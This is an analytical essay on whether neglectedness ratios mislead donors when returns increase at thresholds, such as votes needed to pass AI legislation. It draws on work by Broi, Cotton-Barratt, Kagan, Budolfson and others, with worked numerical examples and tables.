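Côté and Steuwer think the comparison between smooth and lumpy causes is incomplete, and that a donor may reasonably choose either. They accept that a donor who dislikes poorly known odds has a reason to choose proven programmes, but they think this dislike is optional, so evaluators can't call it a mistake to fund a campaign instead. Donors can still favour groups that are well organised and have a record of meeting their own goals. Côté and Steuwer also cite laboratory work suggesting that customs change faster when polls reveal a hidden wish for change and when someone compensates the first people to abandon the custom.

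### Low-hanging fruit and buried gold

Critics have often accused effective altruism of ignoring institutions, and some trace the fault to its principles. Alexander Dietz argues that people who each try to do the most good as individuals can miss a better outcome that they could reach only together. Broi (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, doubts this, because people who see that a joint project would do more good already have a reason to talk and arrange it. Broi instead directs the criticism at two working assumptions, that returns diminish and that donors should start with "low-hanging fruit", the cheap opportunities that do a lot of good at first and then run out.

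Broi calls an intervention "systemic" if its marginal returns increase at some large amount of resources. For instance, an institution may resist small efforts but change in response to a large enough one. Someone who assumes diminishing returns rules out such interventions without examining them. As evidence that the assumption is common, Broi quotes William MacAskill, one of the movement's leading thinkers, who said in a TED talk, "More neglected is better, because of diminishing returns."

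Cotton-Barratt compared choosing a cause to prospecting, where the first people to reach a new area can pick nuggets of gold off the ground. Broi replied that there might also be a large seam deep below, which takes many people to reach. If the seam is rich enough, the prospectors should all start digging instead of picking up nuggets.

Prospectors who only collect nuggets have no reason to save their resources, because they can put each new person to work at once. They also need little coordination, except to avoid crowding onto the same patch. Prospectors seeking a buried seam may have to wait until they have enough people, and then agree on where to dig. Broi illustrates this with a game in which Alice and Bob each choose between a systemic project, A, and an ordinary one, B. The numbers are the total good done.

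| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses A | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice chooses B | 0.6 | 1 |

Project B has diminishing returns, because the first person adds 0.6 and the second adds only 0.4. Project A produces nothing until both people join, and then it produces 2. If Alice expects Bob to choose B, she should choose it too. If she knows he will choose A, the total will be 2 if she joins him and 0.6 if she chooses B.

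Alice's decision depends on the probability *q* that Bob chooses A. The expected total is 0.6 + 1.4*q* if she chooses A and 1 − 0.4*q* if she chooses B, so A is better whenever *q* is above two-ninths, or about 22%, which means she doesn't need much assurance. But if she assumes diminishing returns, she won't even ask Bob, because a project that achieves nothing with one person looks unlikely to achieve much with two. Broi thinks effective altruists would miss a systemic project in this way, failing to coordinate because they had misjudged its value.

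Funding the easier project first can also make the larger change harder. Broi cites Joshua Kissel's suggestion that when a charity provides a service in place of the state, the people most likely to press the government for better services turn to the charity instead. Some animal advocates similarly worry that modest welfare reforms draw attention away from ending the use of animals altogether. A voluntary White House accord might likewise use up the pressure for a binding AI law. A donor who assesses each project separately would miss the damage that the smaller one can do to the larger.

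Broi acknowledges that the argument is conditional. It shows that effective altruists might overlook a good systemic project if one existed, but Broi finds it hard to name an uncontroversial example. More study is needed on whether researchers in the movement apply the two assumptions so rigidly, and 80,000 Hours, at least, allows for exceptions. Broi also concedes that expected returns may still diminish if nobody knows where a threshold lies, which is the basis of the opposing view.

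### How funders should act when returns increase

If returns increase over the range a funder can afford, spreading money around is usually a mistake. Suppose the good a project does grows with the square of its funding. A project with $2 million then does four times as much good as one with $1 million, so giving $2 million to one project does twice as much good as splitting it equally between two identical ones. Splitting is better when returns diminish. If the good done grows with the square root of funding, the split does about 1.4 times as much good as the single grant.

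When returns follow an S-curve, a funder who can afford several similar projects should generally fund one to about the size where its average return peaks before starting the next. This means comparing whole projects by the best result each could achieve, the cost of that result and its likelihood. Choosing the best use of the next dollar can lead to the wrong choice, because that dollar may always do more in a cause with smooth returns than at the bottom of a steep curve. In the earlier example, the research programme, at $5 per dollar, would look like the better use of each dollar until the bill was one vote short.

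Small changes of opinion also matter more when returns increase with scale. If returns diminish, a funder who becomes slightly less optimistic about a project trims the grant slightly. If they increase, a project worth funding at all is usually worth funding on a large scale, so the same change can turn a very large grant into nothing. It's therefore worth spending more on research before deciding.

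When returns diminish, funders can also work fairly independently. Each looks for the best remaining opportunity and moves on if another funder has already filled it. But suppose ten donors face ten equally good campaigns, and each campaign needs money from all ten donors to succeed. If the donors choose at random without talking, the chance that they all pick the same campaign is one in a billion. They would do better to agree on one, or to each pick the most obvious one.

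Conditional pledges reduce the risk of giving first. A donor with $500,000 could pledge it to the bill that is $1.1 million short, on condition that others give the remaining $600,000. If they don't, the donor keeps the money and can give it to research. This works only if the bill is still pending when the pledges come in and the campaign's estimate of the gap is roughly right.

The squared curve also supports taking risks. A funder with $1 million who takes an even chance of doubling it or losing everything can expect to do twice as much good as by spending the $1 million directly. The risk is worth taking if the chance of success is above 25%, whereas with square-root returns it would have to be above 71%. The same reasoning applies to choices between strategies. A campaign with a 20% chance of winning every vote it needs can be a better bet than one that is certain to win half of them.

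All this advice depends on the curve staying steep across the funder's own budget. If a donor can move a campaign only slightly along the curve, it is nearly straight over that range, and the donor has little reason to gamble.

### When a cause is too neglected

Returns can increase even without a vote or a tipping point, because starting work on an unfamiliar problem takes effort of its own. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, argues that this can make extreme neglect a disadvantage. Šimčikas had been looking at animal welfare issues that almost nobody worked on, including baitfish, fish stocking, and rodents fed to pet snakes. At first, their neglect seemed purely an advantage.

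But the first people to work on such an issue have to build knowledge from scratch. They probably need a new organisation, where nobody has the experience to train anyone else. They also have to win support for a problem that most people have never heard of. A donor who funds a well-known service, such as a suicide hotline, avoids most of this because experienced organisations already exist and the public understands what they do.

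Šimčikas calls this "only a minor argument" against new causes, since early work also reveals whether a cause is promising. The argument also gives donors a reason to be patient if the first grants achieve nothing visible. The cause may still be good, and donors should ask what it could achieve once someone has paid the start-up costs.

In the comments under *A cause can be too neglected*, one reader objected that the full three-factor formula already covers the problem through solvability. Šimčikas agreed, but added that the formula fails for a completely new cause, where any funding is an infinite percentage increase. Another commenter proposed measuring neglectedness against an investment of a stated size instead of one extra dollar. That seems the better fix, because it would distinguish donors who can pay the start-up costs from those who can't.

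Start-up costs are a milder problem than a tipping point. Once someone has paid them, ordinary diminishing returns can set in, much as with the water treatment plant. Some of the investment also carries over, since experienced lobbyists can use their skills on a new issue. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by late 2026, so advocates had probably paid most of these costs for American AI policy as a whole, though they might not have for a narrow technical question within it.

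Donny Feng, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives passing legislation as an example of work that takes a lot of resources before it produces any benefit. Feng says returns can also increase because people get better at a task with practice, and because some measures, such as AI safety laws, become more valuable as more places adopt them. AI safety laws may not always fit that pattern. A second country's law might close a loophole that companies were using to avoid the first, or it might add little because the first already governs how companies build models for every market.

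Feng's main example is solar power, which attracted most of a record $386 billion of investment in renewable energy in the first half of 2025 but supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that a donor who avoided solar because it was crowded would miss the gains from building a system around it. This is a good reason not to assume that a well-funded problem is solved, but it doesn't show that adding a charitable dollar to hundreds of billions achieves much. Solar costs also fall gradually, so the example provides little evidence about steps.

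### What the argument needs

A step can make the neglectedness ratio misleading in a particular campaign only if the returns really do jump at a threshold. A formal vote doesn't guarantee such a jump, since sponsors can sometimes rewrite a bill to suit the support they have. Partial results can also be valuable, as when a defeated bill leads companies to change their practices. Either would make the returns smoother than a pass-or-fail vote suggests.

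A donor also needs a rough idea of where the step is, though not a precise one. If the earlier donor's $1.1 million exactly covers the bill's remaining gap, it does $51 million of good, compared with about $5 million in research. Now suppose the donor knows only that the gap is between zero and $50 million, with every amount equally likely. The chance of covering it is 2.2%, and the expected benefit falls to about $1.1 million, so research is better. The bill would be the better choice if the top of the range were below about $11 million.

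Côté and Steuwer argue that campaigners usually can't locate the tipping point. That is a good reason to distrust a low score based on past returns, but it is an equally good reason to distrust a confident plan to concentrate money on reaching that point. Their conclusion that donors may choose either kind of cause fits this ignorance better than the advice to put everything into one campaign.

Finally, even a donor who knows the exact vote count needs enough money to cover the gap, or partners who will supply the rest.

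## The case that uncertainty smooths the steps

A donor who knows that a bill is 11 votes short can see that winning one more vote would achieve nothing, but donors rarely know that much. If the next vote might be the one that passes the bill, a small gift has a small chance of producing the full benefit of passing it. Defenders of neglectedness ratios argue that donors should count this chance, and that it usually changes smoothly as funding increases. The simplest version of the argument comes from a debate about buying chicken.

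### One chance in 25 of a large effect

The philosophers Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have each defended the triggering argument. They direct it at shoppers who think factory farming is cruel but buy a chicken anyway because they believe the industry is too big to respond to one purchase.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th triggers another order. A shopper who doesn't know the tally therefore has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, and the expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. The expected effect is the same for any crate size *T*, because the chance of triggering an order is 1/*T* and the order is for *T* chickens.

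Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, makes the same point with larger numbers. Suppose the industry cuts production only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and each used to eat 25 birds a year. One person who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year. Norcross treats that as equivalent to sparing 25 a year for certain.

The day's total matters more than a shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home, so even the 50th customer makes no difference. If exactly 50 people buy, each of them makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered only one crate after 49 sales. Kagan points out that a shopper who can't predict the total has a 1/25 chance of being in a group where each purchase triggers an extra crate of 25, so the expected effect is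 still one chicken.

The calculation assumes that the shopper has no special information. Someone who learned that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day would know that a 67th purchase was harmless. A known buffer between present sales and the next order would also weaken the triggering argument, which Budolfson (2018) disputes more generally in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*. In *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, Norcross answers critics who say that real supply chains are more complicated than the argument allows.

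The same argument applies to the bill that needed 51 votes at $100,000 each and would do $51 million of good. Suppose a donor thinks the bill is between one and 51 votes short, with every number equally likely. One more vote has a 1/51 chance of passing it, so a $100,000 gift does $1 million of good in expectation. That is $10 per dollar, the same as the average return on the whole campaign.

So a small donor who doesn't know the size of the gap has a reason to contribute. But this uncertainty alone doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer neglected causes. If every gap is equally likely, the tenth extra vote adds as much to the chance of success as the first, so the expected return is linear and the neglectedness ratio is uninformative. The ratio becomes informative only with a further assumption about the shape of the donor's probability distribution over gaps.

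### The odds of casting the deciding vote

Elections are a good test of this reasoning because they have a sharp threshold and forecasters have measured the uncertainty around it. A single vote in a presidential election almost never changes the result, though in principle it could.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated the odds of one vote making a difference a week before the 2008 election. They multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would be tied if its votes were necessary. An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, used state forecasts to make a similar calculation for 1992. Gelman (2016) repeated the calculation with Kremp, who ran an open-source election forecast, and Neyman (2024), in *The value of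 a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, made an estimate for people deciding whether to donate.

| Election | Voter | Chance of deciding the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Typical voter | 1 in 10 million | *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* |
| 2008 | Average across the country | 1 in 60 million | Gelman and colleagues |
| 2008 | New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado | 1 in 10 million | Gelman and colleagues |
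| 2016 | New Hampshire or Colorado | 1 in 1 million | Gelman |
| 2024 | Pennsylvania | 1 in 3 million | Neyman |

These odds are long, but shorter than people tend to expect. Suppose a state's result could be anything from a win by 200,000 votes to a loss by 200,000. A tie is then one of about 400,000 possibilities. If the state has a one in three chance of deciding the election, a single vote there has about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of being decisive. Gelman considers estimates of around one in a million fairly solid for this reason, but calls those near one in a billion speculative.

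The estimates also change as news comes in. A week before the 2024 election, Neyman repeated the calculation and got about 1 in 1 million, because the race had stayed close. A commenter who modelled each candidate's Pennsylvania vote separately got 1 in 874,000.

Readers of Gelman's post objected that no single vote would ever settle such a close election, because the courts or a recount would. Gelman replied that one vote can trigger the recount or the lawsuit. The same reasoning applies to legislation, where many thresholds are vague. Party leaders may bring a bill to the floor once it has "enough" support, without having a number in mind. One more sponsor still makes that decision slightly more likely, even if nobody could say afterwards which sponsor made the difference.

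### What a donation does to the chance of winning

Neyman guesses that a donor can win a candidate one more swing-state vote for about $1,000, and estimates a 1 in 6 million chance that one vote in a typical swing state decides the election. A gift of $1 million would then add 1,000 votes and raise the candidate's chance of winning by 1 in 6,000, or about 0.017 percentage points. If 100 people gave $10,000 each, each gift would raise it by a hundredth as much.

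Broi relies on this kind of estimate to answer Dietz's argument about missed joint projects. Dietz's version of the game is the same as Broi's, except that Alice and Bob do no good if they choose differently. Dietz suggested Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign as a possible real case. The whole movement's money might have won her the election, though one member's gift would have achieved nothing.

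Broi replies that this was only one possibility. Clinton might have lost even with all the movement's money, or needed only part of it, or won with none of it. Donors who couldn't tell which was true had no reason to think they were playing Dietz's game. They should have asked how much a gift would change her chance of winning. Because the campaign was already well funded, one gift would change that chance slightly, and several gifts would change it roughly in proportion to their number, or a little less.

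The same reply applies to laws. Broi accepts that actual returns jump when a law passes, but points out that donors have to act on expected returns, which don't jump at the threshold if nobody knows where it is.

Election forecasts support Broi's view that there is no jump. According to *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing* (2024), a candidate in a close race who gains 0.4 percentage points of the vote gains about 10 points in the chance of winning. The chance of winning rises steeply with vote share, but it rises continuously.

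Whether returns diminish depends on where the candidate starts. The 0.4-point figure fits a bell curve of forecast errors with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. On that curve, successive gains of 0.4 points take a candidate in an even race from a 50% chance of winning to 60%, 69% and then 77%, with each gain adding less than the one before. A candidate who is 1.6 points short of half the vote starts with a 16% chance, and the same gains raise it to 23%, 31%, 40% and then 50%, with each adding more than the one before.

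This kind of uncertainty turns a step into an S-curve. A small donor can safely treat the curve as straight, as Broi says, but a campaign that knows it is behind still faces increasing returns. Returns diminish from the start only if the uncertainty is much wider than a pollster's margin of error.

### A cost between $1 million and $1 billion

Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty assumes uncertainty that wide. It keeps the all-or-nothing threshold *D* but treats it as log-uniform, meaning that *D* is equally likely to fall in each doubling of the possible cost. For example, a campaign might be as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 million and $1 billion.

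Call the lowest plausible cost *a* and the highest *b*. On a logarithmic scale, *D* is equally likely to fall anywhere between ln(*a*) and ln(*b*). The chance that spending *R* is enough is the share of that interval that lies below ln(*R*):

chance of success = (ln(*R*) − ln(*a*)) / (ln(*b*) − ln(*a*)) = ln(*R*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

The slope of this curve gives the extra chance from one more dollar:

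marginal chance = 1 / (*R* × ln(*b*/*a*))

Since *a* and *b* are fixed, the marginal chance is inversely proportional to *R*. Multiplying it by the value of the law gives the same form as S × T / R, the expression behind the neglectedness ratio, with 1/ln(*b*/*a*) as the tractability term. The expected returns from an all-or-nothing law are therefore logarithmic, purely because nobody knows how many resources are needed to pass it.

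With *a* at $1 million and *b* at $1 billion, ln(*b*/*a*) is about 6.9. Each doubling of spending adds ln(2)/6.9, or about 10 percentage points, to the chance of success, whether it takes the total from $2 million to $4 million or from $200 million to $400 million. An extra $1 million adds about 1.4 points at $10 million, roughly ten times the 0.14 points it adds at $100 million.

These are the chances as they look before anyone has spent anything. A donor who arrives after advocates have spent $100 million without success knows more than that, because the cost can't be $100 million or less. Cotton-Barratt handles this by cutting off the part of the range that experience has ruled out and rescaling the rest, which replaces *a* with *R*:

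marginal chance after failure = 1 / (*R* × ln(*b*/*R*))

| Spent without success | Chance per extra $1 million, judged at the start | Chance per extra $1 million, after failure so far |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| $100 million | 0.14 points | 0.43 points |
| $900 million | 0.016 points | 1.1 points |

Failure at any level of spending raises the chance that further spending will succeed, because the same total probability is spread over fewer remaining possibilities. The increase is larger for a campaign that has spent more, since less of the range remains. The tenfold ratio between the chances at $10 million and $100 million therefore shrinks to fivefold.

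The model breaks down in the last row. Once about $370 million has been spent without success, the marginal chance of success starts to rise again, because success by $1 billion is certain in the model. In practice, few advocates who had spent $900 million without success would conclude that they were close to it.

Dropping that certainty brings the ratio most of the way back. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the law can pass at any price, and that if it can, the cost lies in the same range. If $10 million has been spent without success, an extra $1 million adds about 0.87 percentage points to the chance of passing the law. After $100 million, it adds about 0.11 points, a ratio of eight to one. Raising the ceiling to $1 trillion instead also gives eight to one.

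With no ceiling, the ratio is exactly ten to one. Cotton-Barratt gets this result by assuming complete ignorance of the problem's scale, which leads to a Pareto distribution, with a long tail of very high resource requirements. The chance that the next unit of resources succeeds is then α/*R*, where α is a constant to be estimated from similar solved problems. Benja Fallenstein and co-author Mennen had proposed the same distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI.

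So for two campaigns with these same ranges, a tenfold gap in resources implies a fivefold to tenfold gap in returns. The ratio correctly points towards the less funded campaign in each case, though reading it literally may overstate that campaign's advantage by a factor of two.

### Why a bad guess about difficulty does limited damage

In a follow-up essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt argues that donors need only a rough estimate of the highest plausible cost of passing a law, because that estimate enters the formula only through a logarithm. If this ceiling is ten times the amount already spent, ln(*b*/*R*) is 2.3. If it is 1,000 times that amount, ln(*b*/*R*) is 6.9. A 100-fold error in the ceiling therefore changes the estimated return by a factor of three, while the same error in the amount already spent changes it by a factor of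 about 100.

Cotton-Barratt suggests that tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate but often matters less than the other two, so mistakes about it do little harm. This is a serious reply to the complaint that a neglectedness ratio ignores tractability.

But the logarithm is only one part of tractability in the essay. The other parts are the chance that the problem is solvable at all and an adjustment for whether current spending is in a range where success is plausible. Either can cut the return to almost nothing, and for a bill the president has promised to veto, they matter far more than the ceiling does.

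### Bringing a law forward

The follow-up essay also changes what counts as a donor's effect. If other people will keep working on a problem until they solve it, an extra dollar today mainly makes the solution come sooner. Norcross makes a similar point about giving up chicken. Even someone who isn't the 10,000th person to do it shortens the wait until the industry has lost that many customers.

Suppose advocates spend $10 million a year on a law that would do $50 million of good for every year it is in force. A donor who adds $1 million brings them to the threshold a tenth of a year sooner, which is worth about $5 million, or $5 per dollar. If the advocates spend $100 million a year, the same gift brings the law forward by only a hundredth of a year and is worth 50 cents per dollar. This is the same tenfold ratio as before, except that it now compares annual budgets rather than total spending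 to date.

This version of the argument works even if everyone knows where the threshold is. In the earlier example, a donor gave $500,000 toward a bill that was $1.1 million short, and the money was wasted because nobody else gave. If other donors will fill the rest of the gap over the next two years, the same $500,000 gets the law passed sooner, and the donor who pays for the last vote deserves no special credit.

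The calculation holds only if earlier progress lasts, other funders don't give less in response, and the law could pass at any time. If the bill has one realistic date for a vote, the money can't make it pass sooner, and it either closes the gap by then or doesn't.

### From one law to a field of laws

The argument so far covers expected returns on a single problem, where the actual result still comes all at once. Under Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns, the total actual results across a whole field should also grow roughly with the logarithm of resources. This is a stronger claim, and it is meant to cover lobbying for related policy changes as well as research.

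Suppose 30 AI measures would each do the same amount of good. Ten would cost $1 million each to pass, ten $10 million each and ten $100 million each. Advocates who start with the cheapest pass the first ten for $10 million. The next ten cost another $100 million and the last ten another $1 billion. Each law is still a step, but the number of laws passed rises by ten with each roughly tenfold increase in total spending.

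In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt explains that the example assumes difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no problem is worth far more than the others. Advocates don't have to know which problems are best, because returns are roughly logarithmic whether they tackle problems in order of value for money or start with the easiest.

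Splitting money equally among all the problems makes returns diminish more slowly. Cotton-Barratt tested this with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under logarithmic returns, doubling total resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 would halve the marginal return. In the test, the marginal return fell by a factor of only 1.4, because work had become concentrated on the few remaining problems. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. A neglectedness ratio would therefore overstate the case for the smaller field in the 100-problem test, but hardly at all in the 200-problem test.

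The evidence for the law comes from outside politics. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly steady despite exponentially growing investment. In manufacturing, each doubling of output tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. Quality of life also seems to rise with the logarithm of consumption.

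These examples make the pattern plausible for activities with many separate opportunities, but none of them measures lobbying. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that even the drug figures have other possible explanations. Applying the law to advocacy depends on the assumptions about how the problems are distributed, and catastrophic-risk governance may not satisfy them. If one binding federal statute on frontier models would do more good than every smaller measure combined, the field's results will jump when it passes. For fields like that, Cotton-Barratt advises returning to the model of a single problem, where only the expected returns are smooth.

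### When the smoothing holds

A donor needs to be unsure of the cost by orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that, for any amount X, the donor should put no more than a 30% chance on the cost lying between X and ten times X. This is demanding, though the 30% figure is adjustable. Even a donor who spreads probability evenly across the three factors of ten from $1 million to $1 billion narrowly fails, since each holds a third of it. A campaign manager who thinks a bill will cost between $4 million and $6 million fails by a wide margin, so uncertainty does little to smooth the step for that manager.

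Advocates must also have already put in any minimum effort that success is known to require. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work. Units before the 1,000th have no chance of completing the task.

Suppose the cost of passing each of two similar laws is log-uniformly distributed between $20 million and $1 billion. The campaign for the first law has spent $5 million and the campaign for the second has spent $25 million, both without success. Another $1 million has no chance of passing the first law and about a 1.1% chance of passing the second, even though the ratio favours the first campaign by five to one. The first campaign is the better choice only if other donors will raise its spending above $20 million, in which case an early gift helps the law pass sooner.

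Finally, the donor has to judge gifts by their expected results. Matheny (2002) argues that utilitarians deciding whether to buy meat have no alternative, because they can't base decisions on actual results. Donors who aren't utilitarians have more room to disagree. Someone who gives $1 million to the campaign at $10 million has about a 98% chance of seeing no law as a result, and Côté and Steuwer allow that a person may reasonably dislike such odds.

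A large foundation can reduce this problem by funding many campaigns. If it funded 100, and each gift had an independent 2.2% chance of producing a win, it would have about an 89% chance of at least one win. But the outcomes of AI bills in the same Congress aren't independent, because the bills face many of the same committee chairs and the same president. A foundation that funded campaigns for all of them could easily win several or none.

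## How well advocates can know their distance from the threshold

The expected return on effort is smooth across a threshold only for someone who doesn't know where the threshold is. A shopper has almost no way of finding out how close a supplier is to ordering another crate of chickens, but a lobbyist can ask members' offices how close a bill is to passing.

### The 18,001st T-shirt

Budolfson builds his objection to the triggering argument around an imaginary business. Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement and has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month for many years. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 for the next one.

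The 18,001st sale would therefore cause 5,000 extra shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, each customer has a 1/5,000 chance of triggering them, so buying one shirt should cause one more shirt in expectation. But a customer who knows Richard's sales history knows this month's total will almost certainly be well below 18,000. Suppose sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, which puts about 95% of months in the usual range. One purchase then causes less than a millionth of a shirt in expectation.

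A buffer is the known gap between usual sales and the threshold. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have many of them. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and ranchers who lease government land tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, regardless of small changes in the price of beef. A buffer can be small as long as people can rely on it. Budolfson adds that even a purchase that did get past the buffers might do very little, because a one-cent change in the price of cattle would hardly affect the number of cattle that ranchers breed.

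The bill that needed 51 votes had a buffer of this kind when everyone knew that it was 11 votes short.

### How much the replies rescue

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds but don't remove them. If buffers put the thresholds further apart, each purchase is less likely to trigger a change, but the change is larger when it comes. Small effects on profits can also influence who goes into ranching years later. Hedden thinks the T-shirt example works only because Budolfson gives the customer both the sales history and the threshold. In the real chicken market, even industry experts don't know how far current demand is from the next threshold, and knowing only that buffers exist doesn't help much.

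This is a good defence of the triggering argument for shoppers, but Hedden concedes that it depends on what a person knows. As people learn more about the threshold and about what others will do, the expected effect of their own action usually falls towards zero. It rises only in the rare case where they learn they are right at the threshold. Hedden therefore treats elections differently from food, since citizens can tell from polls and the voting rule roughly where they stand. A bill is more like an election than the chicken market, so Hedden's defence works better for an outside donor than for the campaign's own lobbyist, who knows more about the likely vote.

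Hedden also mentions a case in which ignorance doesn't help, where someone knows neither the threshold nor the level of demand but does know that the two are far apart because whoever runs the system keeps them that way. Hedden sees little sign of this among thousands of independent farmers. It's easier to imagine in a legislature, where a party leader might keep in reserve a few reluctant members who will vote yes only if the bill would otherwise fail. One more supporter would then only spare one of those members from voting yes.

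Hedden also points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, buying one is wrong even if it causes only 0.01 extra chickens in expectation. This helps donors less than shoppers, because donors are choosing between good causes and need to compare their expected returns. If a buffer cuts a bill's expected return from $10 per dollar to 10 cents, research that returns $5 per dollar becomes 50 times better than the bill.

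Not knowing how many votes a bill lacks can make a gift's expected return respectable, but finding out is still worthwhile if it costs little. The earlier donor with $100,000, who thought the bill was between one and 51 votes short, could expect a gift to do $1 million of good. If the donor learns the count first, there is a 1/51 chance that the gift will pass the bill and do $51 million of good. In the other 50 cases, the donor can give to research instead and do $500,000 of good. The expected total rises to about $1.49 million.

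The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), argues that knowledge of a buffer is useful only while other people's behaviour stays predictable, and social movements try to change that behaviour. People who are thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons can't be sure how many others will soon do the same. Chappell accepts that this is open to reasonable dispute. For bills, his argument seems strongest early in a campaign, when an accident or a scandal could still change many votes. It is much weaker in the week before a vote, and it has little force when the buffer comes from the party balance of a chamber, which usually changes only at elections.

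Chappell's *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) describes two further mistakes. "Rounding to zero" means treating a tiny chance as no chance. The "chunky" fallacy is to claim that a system responds to large changes but not to small ones, although enough small changes make a large one. Both are real mistakes, but Budolfson makes neither. He accepts that Richard's business has an exact tipping point and that the chance of reaching it is above zero. He argues that this chance is far too small for the expected effect to match the average, and Chappell's warnings don't refute that wherever people have good information.

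### Zeros elsewhere in the chain

A donation can also fail to have any effect before it gets near a vote. Budolfson and Spears, in a chapter of the book *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues*, write the good done by a donated dollar as a product of three factors:

good done per unit of activity × activity per dollar of budget × budget per dollar donated

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. The "hidden zero problem" is that evaluators may study a charity's work carefully but never check whether a donation increases its budget. Budolfson and Spears give the example of billionaires who top up charities to a target set in advance. If an ordinary donor gives $1,000, the billionaires give $1,000 less, and the charity does what it would have done anyway. The argument concerns only what an individual's gift achieves, and doesn't imply that the charity should close or do different work.

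The chain is longer for a group that campaigns for a bill. The table uses the same bill as before, for a donor who thinks the bill is between one and 51 votes short.

| Factor | Value in the example | What could make it zero |
|---|---|---|
| Budget added per dollar donated | $1 | A foundation gives a dollar less |
| Votes won per dollar of budget | 1 per $100,000 | The group can't hire anyone before the vote |
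| Chance of passage added per vote | 1 in 51 | The bill is far short, or already safe |
| Good done if the bill passes | $51 million | Officials never enforce the law |

Multiplying the values gives $10 of good per dollar. If a foundation cuts its grant by 40 cents for every dollar that others give, the figure falls to $6. If it cuts a full dollar, the gift does nothing for the bill, and its real effect is whatever the foundation does with the money it saves. A buffer makes the chance added per vote zero or nearly zero. A neglectedness ratio doesn't account for the foundation's cuts or the buffer.

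Some evidence suggests that new donations don't usually displace existing funding. Walsh (2025) studied $5 billion that the billionaire MacKenzie Scott gave to 567 American nonprofits from 2020 to 2022, an average of nearly $9 million each. Compared with similar organisations that received no such gift, the recipients spent the full average gift within two years and attracted further contributions worth 64% of it. But a large, well-publicised gift may act as an endorsement, which a small one doesn't. American tax law also limits lobbying by nonprofits of this kind, so the sample probably includes few groups that work mainly on getting bills passed. A donor to an advocacy group would learn more by asking its largest funder what happens if the group raises more than expected.

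### A bill that costs about $10 million

Now suppose that donation budgets do rise and advocates have good information about the cost of winning. A bill faces one vote on a fixed date, and donors must set the campaign's budget beforehand. From past campaigns, advocates estimate that passing the bill will cost $10 million, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $2 million. They are therefore about 95% sure that the cost is between $6 million and $14 million.

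With a budget of *R* million dollars, the chance of passing the bill is the share of that bell curve below *R*:

chance of success = Φ((*R* − 10) / 2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A small gift increases the chance in proportion to the height of the bell curve at *R*. At a budget of $4 million, extra money adds about 0.2 percentage points per $1 million. At $10 million it adds 20 points per $1 million. At $16 million it adds 0.2 again, because the bill is almost certain to pass already. (These are rates for small gifts. A full $1 million on top of $4 million adds about 0.5 points, since the curve gets steeper along the way.)

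Suppose two such bills are equally valuable and equally hard to pass, but one has a budget of $4 million and the other has $10 million. A small gift does 90 times as much good for the bill with $10 million as for the bill with $4 million. The neglectedness ratio wrongly implies that the gift does 2.5 times as much good for the bill with $4 million.

For a donor with $8 million, the more neglected bill is the better choice, though it is a very bad one for a small donor. Raising its budget from $4 million to $12 million lifts its chance of passing from about 0.1% to 84%. That is 10.5 points per $1 million, nearly 50 times the rate available to a small donor at the same starting point. Adding the same $8 million to the other bill lifts its chance from 50% to almost 100%, or only about 6 points per $1 million.

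These differences shrink when advocates know less about their distance from the threshold. In the next table, the mean stays at $10 million and the standard deviation increases. The figures are percentage points added per $1 million.

| Standard deviation | Small gift at $4 million | Small gift at $10 million | Small gift at $16 million | Average from $4 million to $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
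| $2 million | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| $4 million | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| $8 million | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

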